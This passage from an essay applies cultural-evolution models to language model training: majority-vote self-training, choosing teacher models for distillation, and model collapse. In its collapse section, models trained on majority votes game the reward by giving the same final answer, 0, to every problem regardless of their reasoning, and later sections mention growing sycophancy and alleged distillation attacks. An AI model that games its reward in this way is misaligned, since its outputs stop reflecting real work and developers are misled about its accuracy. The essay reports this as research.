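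Boyd and Richerson's formula leaves out this exchange between questions because it treats each question as a separate population. A model that learns from votes on one problem may improve on another, whereas a person who follows the majority on how to tie a knot doesn't get better at baking. The formula predicts how accurate the labels will be, and the effect of other questions enters through the learning shift. Wilson and colleagues found that majorities on new problems changed from wrong to right about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. Even so, training on true answers ended with more accurate majorities than training on votes did, so whole runs can differ even when single updates agree.

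### Collapse

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training to maximise the majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Repeated conformity has the same end point.

More samples can't prevent it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which a label can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the vote may miss the most likely answer by chance. For questions with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a vote misses it. The probability of a wrong label is

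B + (1 − 2B)V

With m samples, V is at most e^(−2m(p − ½)²). For 201 samples and an accuracy of 0.60 or 0.40, this bound is about 0.018. The label will therefore be right at least 98% of the time when accuracy is 0.60 and wrong at least 98% of the time when it is 0.40. More samples make the vote a more reliable measure of the model's most common answer.

Wang and colleagues observed majority voting reinforce wrong answers when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where almost none of the majority-vote labels were correct. During training, the share of responses that agreed with the majority rose to nearly 1, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The rise in agreement matters more than the small loss of accuracy, because developers without the true answers would have seen only that the model was becoming more consistent.

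*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the label has recently changed. These measures don't require true answers and can reveal an unstable vote, but they cannot distinguish a stable wrong answer from a stable right one.

Majority-vote training can also collapse in a way the formula doesn't describe. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over three sets of mathematics problems. On problems it hadn't seen, the model's best score was about twice its score before training. On two of the sets, it roughly matched the peak of a model trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the other model's final performance, peaked after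 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case in Qwen2.5-3B. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because the model also answered 0 in all its other responses.

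If each question were a separate population, the most common answer to each would take over, and different questions would keep different answers. Here, one answer, 0, spread across questions to which it was probably never a common response. The shared weights that let good reasoning spread can also spread a habit of answering 0. Because the reward depends only on agreement, a model can easily earn it by giving the same answer every time.

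Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with true answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems.
- They took all the labels from the original model and never updated them. This amounts to one generation of conformity, since later answers don't get a vote. It performed about as well as updating the labels and was more stable.
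- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more likely to be right. Choosing problems by the size of the majority worked as well as choosing them by true accuracy.

The model didn't collapse when it was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It soon gave nearly unanimous answers to each problem, after which every response earned the same reward. Majority voting, like other kinds of selection, had used up the variation it acted on, so training had no further effect.

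### Changing the vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from outside the vote. A second language model turns each response's calculations into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response gets several votes instead of one. With three votes each, for example, three verified responses would outvote six unverified ones.

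On AIME 2024, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for TTRL and 7.7% before training. On MATH-500, where wrong majorities are rarer, it added only 1.6 points to TTRL's 73.0%. The method adds a direct bias towards answers that pass a check, so an uncommon answer can win if it passes. It needs questions whose answers a program can check, and the check may fail if the second model writes the wrong program.

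Yan and colleagues instead reward the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the vote and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points, so on some questions no answer is rewarded. Their method also penalises answers with less than 12.5% of the vote if the model was unusually uncertain while writing them.

With 32 responses per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% under TTRL. With 64 responses, the gap was smaller, at 22.8% compared with 19.0%. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with 32 responses, below the 31.6% it reached under TTRL. Yan and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the necessary physics knowledge, and that different ways of writing the same correct answer split its vote.

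These thresholds filter out answers with small vote shares, some of which are correct, but let through wrong answers with large ones. In the earlier examples, a wrong answer with 60% of the vote passes easily, so the rule gives no protection on the questions where accuracy starts at 0.40. A correct answer with 30% of the vote fails, even if each wrong answer has only 10%.

Another approach has the model vote on rephrased versions of each question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), ordinary majority-vote training on a set of mathematics problems sharply reduced the voting accuracy of three Qwen models, while training with rephrased questions stayed stable. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on a question's wording, but it will usually not expose a misconception about the subject. When Wang and colleagues tested the method on five models and six benchmarks, it also collapsed in some cases,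 including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro.

### One model is not a crowd

Majority-vote training has the same algebra as Boyd and Richerson's model but a different source of votes. In their model, a learner observes several people, each of whom may have learned from different sources. TTRL takes a majority vote over 64 responses from one model. The responses are separate random draws, but the same weights produced all of them, so they share that model's systematic errors.

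Majority voting can improve one model and not another, even if both average 60% accuracy. If a model has a 0.60 chance of being right on every question, a vote of three raises its accuracy to 64.8%. If a model is always right on 60% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer on each of the rest, a vote of any size leaves its accuracy at 60%, because its responses to each question are identical.

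Voting across several models is closer to the human case. If three models of the second kind make independent mistakes on questions with two possible answers, their majority is right on 64.8% of the questions. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right on 60%. Models that learned from the same teacher or the same public text will probably share many mistakes, so three of them may provide much less evidence than three independent models would. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards in general are more exposed to correlated errors the less they rest on independent evidence.

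Whether such a vote counts as selection among the models depends on how we measure influence, as it did for the five teachers that refused or complied with a dangerous request.

### Recognising conformity from its results

When D is above 0, a graph of p′ against p is S-shaped, running below the diagonal for uncommon behaviours and above it for common ones. Researchers have often taken such a curve as evidence that people or animals are conformists. Acerbi and colleagues tested that inference with simulated populations of 100 individuals and two behaviours. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a straight line in two situations where nobody favoured the majority. In one, everyone copied at random from the same five individuals. In the other, individuals always copied one of the behaviours when they met it but copied the other only some of the time.

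In *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) replied that neither situation produces the curve under reasonable conditions, and that conformity remains a highly probable cause when the curve appears. They showed that the preference for one behaviour produced an S-shape partly because Acerbi and colleagues had averaged over many simulations. Acerbi and colleagues accepted this in their *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, but noted that real experiments also pool their results. In *Author Correction* (2019), they conceded that part of their reply about a study of great tits was wrong. Smaldino and colleagues don't claim that the curve proves conformity, so the dispute is about how often it misleads in practice.

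Models provide a simple case in which it would mislead. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. If an answer is a single token and there are two possible answers, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 turns a probability p into

p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

A probability of 0.60 becomes 0.69, and 0.40 becomes 0.31. If a student were trained on these samples, its probabilities plotted against the teacher's at a temperature of 1 would form an S-shaped curve, even without a majority vote.

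Acerbi and colleagues recommend checking for existing preferences and for individuals who are copied more than their share. For models, this means testing the base model before training and recording how much data each teacher supplied. An experiment could also train two students from the same base model at the same temperature, one on the majority answer from each set of three and the other on an answer picked at random from the set. If both students copy perfectly and only two answers are possible, their accuracies should differ by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the accuracy of a single answer. The gap is 0.048 when p is 0.60 and twice that when p is about 0.79, so questions near that level would give the clearest test.

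## Choosing a teacher as prestige bias

Learners with prestige bias, unlike conformists, copy the people whom others regard as successful or capable. Henrich and Gil-White set out the standard theory in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They argue that natural selection favoured people who could identify and copy the most successful members of their group. Learners also came to flatter the people they wanted to learn from, to stay close to them. A newcomer who can't yet judge a hunter's skill can therefore choose whom to copy by watching whom the others defer to.

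People often can't tell what made someone successful, so a person who wants to hunt like the best hunter may copy both the long arrows and the lucky charm. Boyd and Richerson's indirect bias can therefore also spread traits that contributed nothing to the success.

A hunter's record of kills is direct evidence of performance, whereas prestige is other people's opinion of the hunter. Hunters with better records usually have more prestige, but a hunter can keep a good reputation after losing the skill it was based on.

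### What developers go by

A developer relies on prestige when picking a teacher because everyone else uses it, and on performance when picking one by its benchmark score, though that score measures how well the model answers questions, not how well it teaches. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* that developers commonly took answers from models that did well on benchmarks, and that most open synthetic datasets depended on closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Those models were both famous and high-scoring, so either prestige or performance could explain the choice. The paper doesn't measure each teacher's share, which is needed to calculate c.

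Price and licence also affect the choice of teacher, though neither is evidence of a model's skill or of how highly others regard it. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital, the American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on data from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model that it could legally learn from.

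The best way for developers to compare teachers is to train students on each and see which students do better. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes such a trial at the French company Mistral. Mistral Medium 3 was larger and more capable than Mistral Small 3.1, but the smaller model consistently produced better students in pretraining. A developer who relied on benchmark scores would have chosen the worse teacher for pretraining.

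### How an unrelated trait spreads

Let q be a teacher's capability, and suppose that each extra point of capability raises its influence by b. Then c = a + bq + e, where a is a constant and e covers everything else that affects the choice. The selection term for any other trait z is

Cov(c, z) = b Cov(q, z) + Cov(e, z)

Suppose ten students learn from four teachers, and the developers look only at capability:

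| Capability | Caution | Students | Cultural fitness, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 0.70 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.6 |

Here b is 0.02 and Cov(q, z) is −2, so the selection term is −0.04. If every student matches its teacher, average caution falls from 0.65 to 0.61, only because the more capable teachers were less cautious. If the caution scores had been in the opposite order, the same choices would have raised the average to 0.69. The tidiness filter changed caution in the same way, except that it selected outputs instead of teachers.

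Now suppose the top teacher's licence forbids training on its outputs, so its four students learn from the teacher that scored 80 instead. Average caution rises to 0.69. Capability still has a slight positive effect on influence (b = 0.004), which contributes −0.008 to the change in average caution. The remaining +0.048 is Cov(e, z), which arises because the licence excluded the least cautious teacher.

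Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, derives the term b Cov(q, z) for human skills, where q is success at hunting and z is a skill such as judging the right arrow length. Henrich allows other factors to affect whom people copy but leaves out any covariance between those factors and the trait. In the licence example, that covariance is the larger part.

The total effect also depends on how concentrated the teaching is, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two variables' standard deviations. In the table, the standard deviations are 0.45 for c and 0.11 for caution, so no arrangement with the same spread of influence could move average caution by more than 0.05. When seven of the ten students share a teacher, the limit rises to 0.12.

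Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, which Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, attributes to fine-tuning on text from Claude. This may be a real case of an unwanted trait being transmitted with a wanted one, since the developers presumably wanted Claude's reasoning and not its name. A filter like LLM-jp-4's, which removed examples containing questions about the model itself, should make this misidentification less likely.

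### The dispute over industrial-scale distillation

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed Claude and GPT models among the teachers used by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI, and also listed Gemini and Grok for DeepSeek. If the agencies are right, a few American models have greatly influenced Chinese ones.

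The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, they accepted that distillation itself is legitimate but objected to how the companies had allegedly obtained the outputs. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) said neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

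Some teacher-student pairs are publicly documented. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

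Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert thinks distillation helps most in early fine-tuning, especially when a model enters a new field, and matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning afterwards. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert judged from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on it.

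In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open American model. That is enough data to make a real difference, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

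These counts measure exposure, so they can't be used to work out how many answers the companies kept. Some of DeepSeek's requests also asked Claude to grade answers, which isn't copying. A model may also have improved mostly through later reinforcement learning. Training the same model again without the American outputs would separate their contribution from that of reinforcement learning, but only the companies could do that with their own training recipes.

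Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now in turn build products on Chinese open models. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's outputs, a habit of Claude's could have reached Inkling through Kimi K2.5, and a record of Inkling's teachers would list only Kimi.

### Henrich's model of copying the best

Henrich used the Price equation to show that a population could lose skills even if every learner copied the best teacher available. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait in Australia had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanian bone tools had become rarer over several thousand years and then disappeared.

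In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. The most likely result is a skill α below that person's, but results vary, and β measures how widely. A few learners therefore surpass the person they copied. Henrich assumes that skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of N people then exceeds the average by about β ln N, which is the selection term. The average copy differs from the original by −α + βε, where ε is about 0.577, and this is the transmission term. Together they give

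change in mean skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The skill improves if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). When α/β is 5, the threshold is about 83 learners. With α = 5 and β = 1, a population of 50 loses 0.51 units of skill per generation, and a population of 200 gains 0.88. For a harder skill, with α/β = 8, the threshold is about 1,670. A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would erode the harder skill while the easier one kept improving, but more slowly. Archaeologists dispute whether population size explains such losses.

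Henrich also considers learners who copy the best person only a share p of the time and otherwise copy a parent. He multiplies the whole change by p, which leaves the threshold the same but assumes that copying a parent causes no average loss. If it causes the usual loss, only the selection term shrinks, and at p = 0.5 the threshold rises from 83 to about 6,900. This version is closer to a developer who often distils from its own previous model.

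If N were the number of plausible teachers in the world, perhaps a few dozen, the formula would predict that hard-to-copy abilities fade from one generation of models to the next. But several of its assumptions don't hold for distillation. A developer can store a teacher's weights and reuse them years later, whereas skilled people die. Henrich also assumes that learners of complex skills rarely improve on them by their own efforts, but reinforcement learning can improve the average student after it has copied its teacher. Other differences make abilities more likely to fade. Students that share a base model, for example, will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers β and raises the threshold.

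The model also assumes that α is the same whichever teacher a learner copies. Experiments with language models contradict this most directly.

### Whether stronger models teach better

Xu and colleagues had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on the answers. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma-2-9b was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b for almost every student, and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 beat the 405-billion one. In a separate comparison with one student, GPT-4 came last of seven teachers. Xu and colleagues suspect this was partly because GPT-4 wrote shorter answers, which the automated judges rated lower.

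Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, repeated the exercise with newer reasoning models. Each of 11 teachers wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, and five base models were trained on each teacher's set. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation between the teachers' own scores and the student's is about 0.34, and it disappears when one poor teacher, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, is left out. LLM-jp-4's teacher, gpt-oss-120b, scored 88.3 itself but was the second-worst teacher for all five students.

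Two of the teachers show how selection and transmission can work against each other in the Price equation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1 and its Qwen-2.5-7B student scored 47.3, while Qwen-3-8B scored 82.5 and its student scored 52.0. Switching from Qwen-3-8B to R1 would add 8.6 points through selection but widen the gap between teacher and student by 13.3 points, so the student's score would fall by 4.7 points.

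Even a teacher weaker than its student can help. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pretrained a student model with 1.7 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary text and a teacher's token probabilities. A teacher less than half the student's size, trained on fewer tokens, improved the student's average accuracy on 15 tests by 1.3% over ordinary pretraining. Among the teachers trained longest, one the same size as the student improved accuracy by 4.3%, more than the 2.8% from one with 8 billion weights.

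*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) offers the main evidence on the other side. Some earlier comparisons had used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage on hard problems. When Kajitsuka and colleagues reran one of these comparisons, most students did worse after distillation than before it, so the comparison mostly showed which teacher did less harm. They then chose tasks on which students had much to learn and kept every correct answer from each teacher. Smaller teachers still sometimes produced better students, but when the teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger one's students were as good or better.

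Most of that benefit came from the number of correct answers rather than better reasoning in each one. A capable teacher can therefore gain influence both because developers are more likely to choose it and because more of its answers pass a test of correctness. Both effects would also spread its other traits.

A teacher's style affects how well its student performs, even when ability is equal. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers. They had almost identical accuracy, but one had learned to reason more briefly. The ordinary version's student scored 58.96 and the brief version's student scored 56.88, perhaps because the brief version skipped steps that a smaller model needs.

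Yang and colleagues propose a way to choose a teacher without training a student on each one. Developers run the student on a sample of each teacher's text and record how unlikely each token is under the student's predictions (its surprisal) and where it ranks among them. The best text has high surprisal, which gives the student something to learn, but consists of tokens the student already ranks near the top. The score is the average rank divided by the average surprisal, and lower is better. Across the five students, the rank correlation between the score and performance after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value. A developer who used the score would choose teachers by how well their text fits the student's existing predictions, regardless of the teachers' reputation.

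## The student's own tendencies as content bias

Even before fine-tuning, a student model assigns higher probability to some text than to other text, which is why Yang and colleagues could use the student's own probabilities to predict which teachers would be good. These tendencies also affect what the student learns from its training text, and this effect is the kind of content bias that enters the transmission term.

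Iterated learning, the method used in the chains of people retelling a story, isolates this bias. Each learner trains only on the previous learner's output, so learners don't choose their teachers and there is no selection. If many chains change in the same direction, transmission must be the cause.

### A learner with a prior

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, describe a learner that estimates how often speakers use each of two words for an object. The learner is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior (a set of expectations) and revises it using data. In this model, the prior has the same effect as extra observations made beforehand.

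For a student model, let k be the number of these imaginary observations and θ the share of them that show the trait. If the student sees n teacher outputs and x of them show the trait, the student's own trait becomes

(kθ + x)/(k + n)

On average, x is n times the teacher's trait z, so the student's expected trait is

z′ = (1 − m)z + mθ, where m = k/(k + n)

The student ends up a fraction m of the way from its teacher to θ. With k = 10, n = 40 and θ = 0.5, m is 0.2, and a teacher at 0.90 produces a student at 0.82. The next two generations average 0.756 and 0.705. The distance to θ shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each generation, so after ten generations it has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.04.

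In the first version of that example, the students of teachers A and B followed this rule with m = 0.3 and θ of about 0.67. With several teachers, the constitutive bias is m times the gap between θ and the teachers' mean, and a graph of students' values against their teachers' values has a slope of 1 − m.

A weak bias is easy to miss in a single generation. With 400 outputs instead of 40, m falls to 0.024, and a student whose teacher is at 0.90 averages 0.89. Even so, half of the distance to θ disappears within about 28 generations. Similarly, in Reali and Griffiths's experiments, people learning words for objects showed no clear bias in a single generation, but after a few generations they obviously preferred to use one word consistently.

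In a language model, k stands for everything that limits how much the training data changes the base model, so fewer passes over the data or a lower learning rate would probably raise it. Researchers can't look k up as a count, and would have to estimate both k and θ from students' behaviour.

### Convergence to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a more general result for a chain of learners. Each learner works out how probable every hypothesis is given the data, where a hypothesis can be a whole language. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. As the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

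This happens because the original data influence later learners only through the chain, while the prior influences every learner directly. Once the distribution of hypotheses matches the prior, the data match what a learner with that prior would expect, so learning from them leaves the distribution unchanged.

The result has four main conditions:

- All learners have the same prior and learn in the same way.
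- Each learner gets data only from the previous one, and knows how a hypothesis produces data.
- The chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, and doesn't cycle through them in a fixed order.
- Learners pick hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability, instead of always taking the most probable one.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, formal and casual. A formal teacher's student is casual 5% of the time, and a casual teacher's student is formal 20% of the time. In the long run, 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80% of students are formal, and the gap between the current share and 80% shrinks by a quarter each generation. If both error rates were zero, the chain would stay where it started, and the third condition would fail.

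The fourth condition matters because learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis tend to exaggerate the prior. A hypothesis that the prior only slightly favours can come to dominate, and the outcome also depends on how much data each learner sees. Fine-tuning a student doesn't obviously match either kind of learner.

The result can also fail to hold when learners have several teachers. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated two grammars with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, where speakers made errors in 5% of utterances. When each learner heard three utterances from one teacher, 60% of the population ended up with the favoured grammar. When each utterance could come from a different teacher and the grammars started out equally common, 98% did. If the favoured grammar started below about 45%, the other grammar took over.

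Smith's learners had become conformists. Each utterance favours its own grammar by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, so two utterances for one grammar and one for another also give odds of 19 to 1 for the majority grammar, before the prior is applied. The learners conform because each must settle on a single grammar. A student that can reproduce a mixture, like the one in the linear model, would blend its teachers' outputs instead.

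Learners in the same chain may also have different priors. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found in simulations and an experiment that the most strongly biased learners have a disproportionate effect on the outcome (*When extremists win*). The linear model produces a similar effect. Suppose a developer picks one of two base models at random for each generation, one with θ = 0.9 and m = 0.5 and the other with θ = 0.3 and m = 0.1. The long-run average weights each θ by its m, which gives (0.45 + 0.03)/0.6 = 0.80, well above the unweighted average of 0.60.

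### Sampling loss and model collapse

A chain can also lose behaviours when its learners have no bias. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of a teacher's outputs, the chance that it is missing from M of them is (1 − p)ᴹ. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 1,000. If the student gives no probability to what it hasn't seen, neither it nor any later model in the chain will produce that behaviour.

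*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* points out that the expected frequency of a rare form stays the same in this process. Some chains lose the behaviour, but it becomes more common in those that keep it, which balances the losses. Biologists call this genetic drift. It differs from a pull towards θ, which moves the average of many chains.

A developer who follows only one lineage can easily confuse chance with bias, because most lineages will eventually lose a rare behaviour by chance. Running many chains from the same teacher helps tell them apart. In the example with 400 outputs, the bias lowers the student's trait by about 0.010, while chance varies it by about 0.015, so one student would be weak evidence of bias. The average of 36 students would have a standard error of about 0.0024, which is small enough to detect the bias.

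Model collapse is the progressive loss of variety and quality in models that train on their own outputs. Rare content tends to disappear first. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), the core problem is that variance shrinks towards zero when each generation's outputs entirely replace the previous data.

Actual networks combine drift with bias. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compared small trained networks with an exact model of drift. Networks that generated sequences assigned some probability to items absent from their training data, so they collapsed more slowly than the drift model predicted but also kept producing spurious items. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

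The first departure resembles a pull towards a prior, and Gilestro reproduced it by adding such a pull. The second makes common outputs even more common, much as sampling at a low temperature does, so it needs a different rule. The linear model therefore describes only some of the biases a student can have.

### Language models in a chain

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues applied iterated learning to language models. They proved that if learners share a prior and always adopt the most probable hypothesis, the chain ends with learners nearly certain of one hypothesis, which is at a peak of the prior but not necessarily the highest one. If a filter rules out some hypotheses, the chain ends at a peak among those that remain.

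In one experiment, models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku inferred which objects switched on a light, then wrote new examples for the next copy of the model. Each copy learned from examples in its prompt, so the weights never changed. To create a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and told the models, with varying emphasis, to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence against this bias, the models became nearly certain under five of the six prompts that the screen did not switch on the light.

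The chains also lost accuracy. For an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples, compared with 7.7 when an outside program checked the rules in each generation.

In another experiment, the models invented acronyms and were biased toward ones that spell common words. Without a filter, the share of such acronyms rose from 20% (4 of 20) in the starting set to 94%. When only acronyms that weren't common words could pass to the next generation, the share ended at 25%.

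Ren and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B over repeated rounds of preference optimisation and found that its answers grew longer. This is weaker evidence of a bias in transmission, because a judge chose the best and worst answers in each round. Longer answers could have spread because the judge preferred them, and asking the judge to favour concise answers slowed the growth.

Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly held steady or faded over repeated fine-tuning. This is compatible with the theory that iterated learning amplifies bias, because every generation restarted from the original model, whose prior did not contain the added trait. Under the linear model, the trait should slowly return to the original model's level, and more slowly with more data. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, a mystical tone stayed roughly constant.

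The rare cases in which a trait grew don't fit a steady pull, but many of them may have been due to chance. Roe and colleagues repeated one case of growing superstitious optimism ten times, changing only the random seeds after the first model, and the trait never grew again. In another case, sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats.

### Ten generations of self-training

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a closer equivalent of iterated learning in which training changes the weights. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B and started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, so every learner began with the same tendencies.

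The experiment had three conditions, with five runs each. The first kept all the text, the second kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest. It scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and whether a summary could preserve its meaning.

The main measure was compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The firm sent a bill to the client" describe the same kind of event in the same form, so such pairs raise the score. The results for LLaMA-2 were:

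| Condition | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| No filter, highly regular starting text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Ordinary model collapse would predict a steady decline, not the rise in the first three generations. That rise also appeared in Mistral-7B and in a separate test of how well the LLaMA-2 models interpreted new combinations of familiar words. The linear model doesn't predict a rise followed by a fall either, because in that model a trait moves a fixed fraction of the way towards one θ each generation.

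At least two processes must have been involved. Guo and colleagues argue that learning first makes language more systematic, because regular patterns are easier to learn, and later makes it too simple to express much. Their other measurements support this order. The variety of meanings in the text barely changed up to generation 3, then fell by about 40% by generation 10.

The last row of the table tests whether the early rise came from cleaning up irregular text. Guo and colleagues generated the starting passages from an artificial grammar with no irregular forms, and compositionality still rose before it fell. But it rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.06 when the starting passages were natural text, so cleaning up may explain part of the original rise. The similar end points, 0.33 and 0.31, are better evidence that the base model's tendencies determine where a chain ends up.

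Comparing the two filters separates the effect of selection from that of transmission. Both discarded 30% of the text, but the random filter had no detectable effect on the final score, while the quality filter kept compositionality above its starting level. Selection among outputs therefore offset the bias in learning. The result was almost the same when a model from another family did the scoring.

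Sampling loss also can't fully explain the changes in verbs. In unfiltered English text, the measure of regular verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and by generation 3 the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung". Chance can remove a rare form such as "wrung", but producing "wringed" requires a learner that extends the regular pattern.

Both base models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion weights. A current frontier model may have different tendencies and may follow its training data more closely, so neither the peak at generation 3 nor the final level of 0.31 should carry over directly. The researchers tested only English. They measured compositionality, which is a property of sentences, so the results provide little evidence about traits such as caution. Guo and colleagues also leave open when fine-tuning behaves like Bayesian learning.

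### Fresh human data and other models' outputs

Human data can change where a chain ends as well as how fast it gets there. Suppose that each student in the linear model also sees r human examples with an average trait of h. The chain then settles at

(kθ + rh)/(k + r)

With k = 10, θ = 0.5 and h = 0.8, 10 human examples per generation move the end point from 0.50 to 0.65, and 90 move it to 0.77. The number of teacher outputs, n, affects only how fast the process reaches the end point.

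Gilestro found a similar rule for sampling loss. When real examples are a small minority, the variety that a chain keeps depends on their number in each generation, not their share of the training set. In the exact model of drift, one real example per generation preserves about two thirds of the source's variety, and ten preserve about 95%. Variety here is the chance that two random outputs differ.

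Preserving rare behaviours takes far more human examples than preserving common ones. A behaviour that appears in 1 of 10,000 human examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. The examples also have to cover the right subject. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics, real data concentrated on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten preserved 7%.

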